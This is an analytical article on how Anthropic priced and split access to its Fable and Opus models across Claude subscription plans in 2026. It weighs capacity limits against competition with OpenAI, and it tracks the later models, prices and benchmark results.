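Anthropic's next decision fits the competitive explanation better. In five days, from 12 to 17 July, it dropped its plan to charge Max subscribers and people with premium seats extra for Fable 5. That was too little time to build a data centre. Anthropic could have rented more chips, but it would have paid a premium to serve people it had just planned to bill by use. By 17 July, Sol had been on general release for eight days, long enough for Anthropic to see whether customers were leaving. But Anthropic also had a few more days of data on demand for Fable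 5, so the capacity explanation remains possible.

In July, Anthropic also twice extended a promotion that raised weekly limits in Claude Code, which used computing capacity that could have gone to Fable 5. If it had been concerned only with saving capacity, it would have let the promotion end. The extensions make more sense as a response to a competitor that had just removed its five-hour limit.

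Anthropic then had a difficult quarter. Its revenue grew by 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz thought it had struggled against OpenAI and others, and gave several possible reasons, such as Fable's data retention rules, the poor reception of recent Opus models (including Claude Opus 5, released after the July decision) and a seasonal drop in use. The revenue figures cover all of Anthropic's business over three months, so they cannot show whether Claude subscribers switched to ChatGPT in the week after Sol came out.

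### Why Pro subscribers were left out

Competition with Sol does not explain why Anthropic excluded Pro. OpenAI offered Sol on Plus as well as on its more expensive plan, so to match it fully, Anthropic would have had to include Fable 5 in every paid Claude plan.

Scarce capacity is a plausible reason for leaving out Pro. Pro is the cheapest paid plan and probably has many more subscribers than Max, so including it could have added a lot of demand. But scarce capacity does not explain why Anthropic drew the line between plans. If weekly limits are proportional to session allowances, a Pro subscriber using the full 50% share would need no more computing per dollar of fees than a Max 5x subscriber, and half as much as a Max 20x subscriber. Anthropic could also have saved capacity by giving every plan a smaller share, such as 25%.

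Dividing access by plan gave Pro subscribers who wanted regular use of Fable 5 a reason to pay another $80 a month, and it brought in extra money from those who stayed on Pro and bought credits. Anthropic never said this was its aim, but the terms would have had that effect regardless of its intent.

A share for Pro subscribers might also have been too small to satisfy them. At the minimum estimate of $7 to $11 a week, it would have covered about two ten-step coding tasks. Anthropic could reasonably have expected it to draw more complaints than thanks.

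Anthropic had confidentially filed the prospectus for its planned share sale shortly before it launched Fable 5. Investors would want to see the company keep growing, which was a reason to give subscribers its best model. They would also look at its margins, which was a reason to charge separately for a model that was expensive to run.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

Both explanations can be true. Capacity affected how much it cost Anthropic to include Fable 5 in a plan, while Sol affected how much business the company might lose by leaving the model out. The staged launch in June and the 50% cap make sense as ways to manage a shortage, and Anthropic had planned the staged launch before Sol was a factor. Competition more easily explains the reversal between 12 and 17 July. Scarce computing and the wish to sell larger plans probably both contributed to Anthropic's decision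 to exclude Pro, but the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

Anthropic's records could settle much of this. If it signed contracts before 9 July for extra computing capacity meant for subscribers, it was probably preparing to restore Fable 5 anyway. If it signed them in the week after Sol's release, or if cancellations rose sharply that week, competition would be the better explanation. Figures for how busy the chips running Fable 5 were in early July would show whether Anthropic had room for Pro subscribers too.

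Outsiders can more easily observe how Anthropic treats Pro later. If it left Pro subscribers out mainly because it was short of computing capacity, it should add its strongest public model to Pro once it has enough affordable capacity. If it has plenty of capacity and still keeps that model for the more expensive plans, it more likely left Pro out to sell those plans.

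## The July terms applied to later models

On 20 July 2026 Android Authority wrote in a headline that Claude was ending the Fable 5 access chaos "once and for all". The basic terms did last, and Anthropic divided access between plans in the same way for the two more Fable models it released over the next four months. But what subscribers got under those terms kept changing, starting with a cheaper model that came out four days after the terms took effect.

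### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on Friday 24 July, as Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that day. Opus 5's API prices were the same as Opus 4.8's and half of Fable 5's. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model came close to Fable 5 overall and beat it on several tests.

| Test | What it measures | Result for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
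| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Software engineering | Ahead of every other model, with more than twice Opus 4.8's score |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | Ahead of every other model |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | Beat Fable 5's best result at just over a third of the cost |
| AutomationBench | Completing business tasks from start to finish | About 1.5 times the pass rate of the next-best model at the same cost |
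| CursorBench 3.2 | Programming | Within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score, at half the cost per task |
| OSS-Fuzz | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Similar to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, far behind at exploiting them |

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, but an outside ranking is consistent with them. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, noted that the new model led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* observed that the future of the Opus line had looked uncertain after Fable 5, except as a fallback for more expensive models.

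The Frontier-Bench comparison probably overstates Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 a little. When a safety classifier stopped either model, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic expected its cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, so some of Fable 5's lower score may come from blocked requests. Subscribers faced the same blocks, though, so the result is still a reasonable guide to what they would get.

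Fable 5 kept a narrow lead over Opus 5 on CursorBench, and an early customer said Opus 5 approached Fable 5's level on FrontierCode. Opus 5 was more clearly behind Mythos 5 in biology research and in exploiting software flaws, but this mattered little to subscribers because Fable 5's classifiers blocked most of this work. Opus 5 became Anthropic's most capable public model for scientific research, and Anthropic began sending it the biology requests that Fable 5 blocked. Max subscribers who made those requests now got answers from a model that Pro subscribers could choose directly.

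### What Pro subscribers were missing after 24 July

Opus 5 became the default model on Max and the strongest model included in Pro. Pro subscribers had lost Fable 5 on 20 July, and Opus 4.8, which scored almost 11 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Pro, had been their best included model for only four days. Opus 5 came within half a percent of Fable 5 on another programming test.

Opus 5 also suited a small allowance better. If usage limits follow API prices, a Pro subscriber could do about twice as many tasks with Opus 5 as with Fable 5. Even if Anthropic had included some Fable 5 use in Pro, many subscribers would probably have saved it for very long jobs, which a Pro allowance could barely cover.

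Anthropic must have known when it announced the lasting terms on 17 July that Opus 5 was about a week away. Judging only from the dates, that may have made it easier to leave Fable 5 out of Pro. Subscribers deciding that weekend whether to pay another $80 a month for Max did not know Opus 5 was coming, and some might have stayed on Pro if they had.

### Fable 5.1

Anthropic first applied the July terms to a later model when it released Fable 5.1. Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription*, published on Wednesday 2 September, dates the release to Monday 31 August. Pro subscribers and people with standard Team seats could select Fable 5.1 but had to pay for it with usage credits. Max plans and premium seats included it, up to half of the weekly limit.

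Anthropic did not offer another one-time credit. Anyone with July credit left could still spend it on the new model, since the credit covered every Claude model until 17 September.

Input and output prices stayed the same, but rereading stored text became 75% cheaper. Anthropic estimated that typical work would cost about 25% less, and that work in which the model takes many steps on its own would cost up to 45% less. The June day of Claude Code use that sheets.works recorded would have cost $210 with Fable 5 and $117 with Fable 5.1. That 44% drop is close to Anthropic's upper estimate because rereading made up most of the bill.

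The price cut did not apply to the use included in Max. Pro subscribers, whom Anthropic had excluded in July, got the full reduction when they paid for Fable, because Anthropic charges credits at API rates. They were the only individual subscribers sure to benefit every time they used the model.

Fable 5.1 defaulted to high effort in Claude Code and to medium effort in the web app and Claude Cowork. At medium effort, an allowance lasts longer but the model's work is somewhat less thorough. Users could change the effort level in the model menu.

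Anthropic also relaxed the safeguards that had drawn complaints in July. Fable 5.1 could identify software vulnerabilities, though it still could not write code to exploit them. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. On harmless questions about biology and medicine, the safeguards took effect 85% less often than at Fable 5's launch.

### The Ultra plan

On 30 October Anthropic renamed its Max 5x plan Max and its Max 20x plan Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that prices stayed at $100 and $200 a month and that neither plan's weekly allowance changed. Anthropic moved existing subscribers to the new names automatically.

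Verified Ultra accounts no longer had a five-hour limit, which was the one substantial change. Most existing subscribers qualified at once, but newer accounts might have to wait. 林 (2026), in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, explains that Anthropic verifies accounts automatically, using factors such as account and payment records, to prevent fraud and abuse. Confirming a phone number at checkout is a separate step and does not remove the limit by itself. Subscribers can tell they have been verified when the "Current session" bar disappears from their usage settings.

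Ultra's old name, Max 20x, made the $200 plan sound larger than it was. 梦瑶 (2026) points out in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制* that "20x" described use within one five-hour session. Ultra's weekly allowance is 10 times Pro's, and the $100 plan's is 5 times Pro's, so all three plans cost $20 a month for each Pro-sized weekly allowance. Max 20x had seemed to offer twice as much use per dollar as Pro when measured by session, but someone who uses the whole week's allowance gets no discount on Ultra.

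Measured by the week, then, a fully used 50% share would need as much computing per dollar of fees on Pro as on Ultra, not half as much.

The Fable cap applies to Ultra as it does to Max. Fable use counts toward the overall weekly limit, so the cap, which Anthropic calls a separate weekly limit for Fable, does not add to a subscriber's allowance. If the weekly limit on Max is 100 units, Ultra's is 200, and up to 100 of those 200 can go to Fable.

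Without the five-hour limit, a verified subscriber can use all 100 in one long run. That suits a model designed to work for days without supervision, and it would have spared people some late nights in July. But a badly planned job with dozens of subagents, which the limit used to stop, can now use up the week's Fable share while the subscriber is asleep.

### Fable 5.2 and its launch offers

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and cut token prices for the first time since Fable 5 came out. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported new rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The price of rereading stored text fell to 20 cents.

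The table applies the prices in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) to the earlier ten-step coding task and to the day recorded by sheets.works. It assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens and that Claude stores text for five minutes at a time. It also includes Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released before Fable 5.2, for comparison.

| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Stored text reread, per million | Ten-step task | The recorded day |
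|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $1.00 | $4.70 | $210 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $0.25 | $3.97 | $117 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.20 | $3.17 | $94 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.20 | $1.68 | $59 |

In July, a Pro subscriber paying full price for credits could run about 17 of these tasks a month before Max became cheaper. With Fable 5.2, they could run 25. Pro subscribers still had to pay for Fable, but the same task cost about a third less.

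Anthropic put Fable 5.2 under the same plan terms as the two earlier Fable models and again offered no one-time credit. On Enterprise plans, the model was initially off unless an administrator enabled it. After seven days, Anthropic added it for everyone whose role already allowed a Fable model, unless the administrator had opted out.

According to *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026), one of Anthropic's temporary launch offers let Pro subscribers and people with standard Team seats use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable. The offer restored the terms that Anthropic had withdrawn from them on 19 July.

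Subscribers whose plans already included Fable got one to three resets of their Fable limit, depending on how long they had subscribed. A reset restores the weekly usage that someone has used up on Fable models, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Fable Limit Reset* (2026), and subscribers have until 8 March 2027 to use it. In the 100-unit example, a reset restores 50 units for someone who has reached the cap but only 10 for someone who has used 10. It also adds little just before the weekly limit resets anyway. Three well-timed resets would add three weeks' worth of Fable use.

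Vonk described the offers as extra room "this week". That description does not fit the resets but may fit the Pro share. Anthropic's main help page on Fable gives no end date for the Pro share. By late November, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* listed Fable on Pro only as "paid with usage credits".

These offers repeated July's temporary access on a smaller scale. Max and Ultra subscribers lost nothing when the offers ended, because their normal share continued. Pro subscribers again had a model that would soon cost extra, but this time Anthropic had already published the lasting terms on its website.

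### When Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and reserving Fable 5.2 for ambitious, open-ended technical work in programming, scientific research and finance. Fable is the only model family the pricing page lists as a paid extra on Pro, so Opus 5.5 appears to be part of the normal Pro allowance.

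According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the model performs at Fable 5.1's level on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. The results published with Fable 5.2 are considerably more impressive.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code fit to merge into a real project) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% |
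| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, Elo rating) | 1669 | 1800 | 1785 |

Opus 5.5 outscored Fable 5.1 on every line of Anthropic's comparison except one, where it trailed by 0.3 percentage points. Pro subscribers, whose plan included Opus 5.5, therefore had little reason to buy credits for Fable before 9 November. Fable 5.2 gave them a reason to buy credits again, mainly for long projects, because it completed almost twice as many of the freelance jobs. Vonk cautions that Anthropic made all of these measurements itself.

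A model that is cheaper per token can cost more per task. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 45.3% at an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 reached 45.5% only at its maximum effort setting, at an average of $12.82. Franzen suggests that Fable makes most sense for jobs where retries already waste time and money, such as a bug that several attempts have failed to fix. A cheaper model can also consult Fable when it gets stuck.

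Fable 5.2 scored lower at maximum effort, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the next setting down.

This comparison matters most to people who pay by the token. Pro subscribers with allowance left pay nothing extra for Opus 5.5 at any effort level, so it makes sense for them to try it first. On Max and Ultra, the better choice depends on how quickly each model uses up the weekly limit, and Anthropic still hasn't published that ratio. If limits follow API costs, Fable 5.2 at high effort could use less of the allowance than Opus 5.5 at maximum effort on a hard programming task.

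### The terms in December 2026

A 3 December copy of Anthropic's help page lists one set of rules for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The cap applies to all three combined, so switching to an older Fable model does not raise it.

| | 20 July 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | | |
| Max plans and premium seats | Fable included, up to half of the weekly limit | The same |
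| Pro and standard Team seats | Usage credits | The same, apart from the launch offer |
| Standard seats on seat-based Enterprise plans | Usage credits, if the organisation allows them | The same |
| **Changed** | | |
| Newest Fable model | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 |
| Its price per million input / output tokens | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| Newest Opus model | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5.5 |
| The $200 plan | Max 20x | Ultra |
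| Five-hour limit on that plan | Yes | None for verified accounts |
| Temporary offer | One-time $100 credit | Fable limit resets until 8 March 2027 |

The more expensive plans now also include monthly API credits for building software on Anthropic's developer platform, worth $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra. These are separate from usage credits. Subscribers cannot spend API credits in the Claude apps or Claude Code, so the credits do not extend their Fable share there.

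Fable's share is still 50%, but the limit it is calculated from has changed. If Anthropic calculated the share from the raised limits in Claude Code, the September cut to those limits reduced the Fable allowance in the earlier example from 75 units to 62.5, without any change to the Fable terms.
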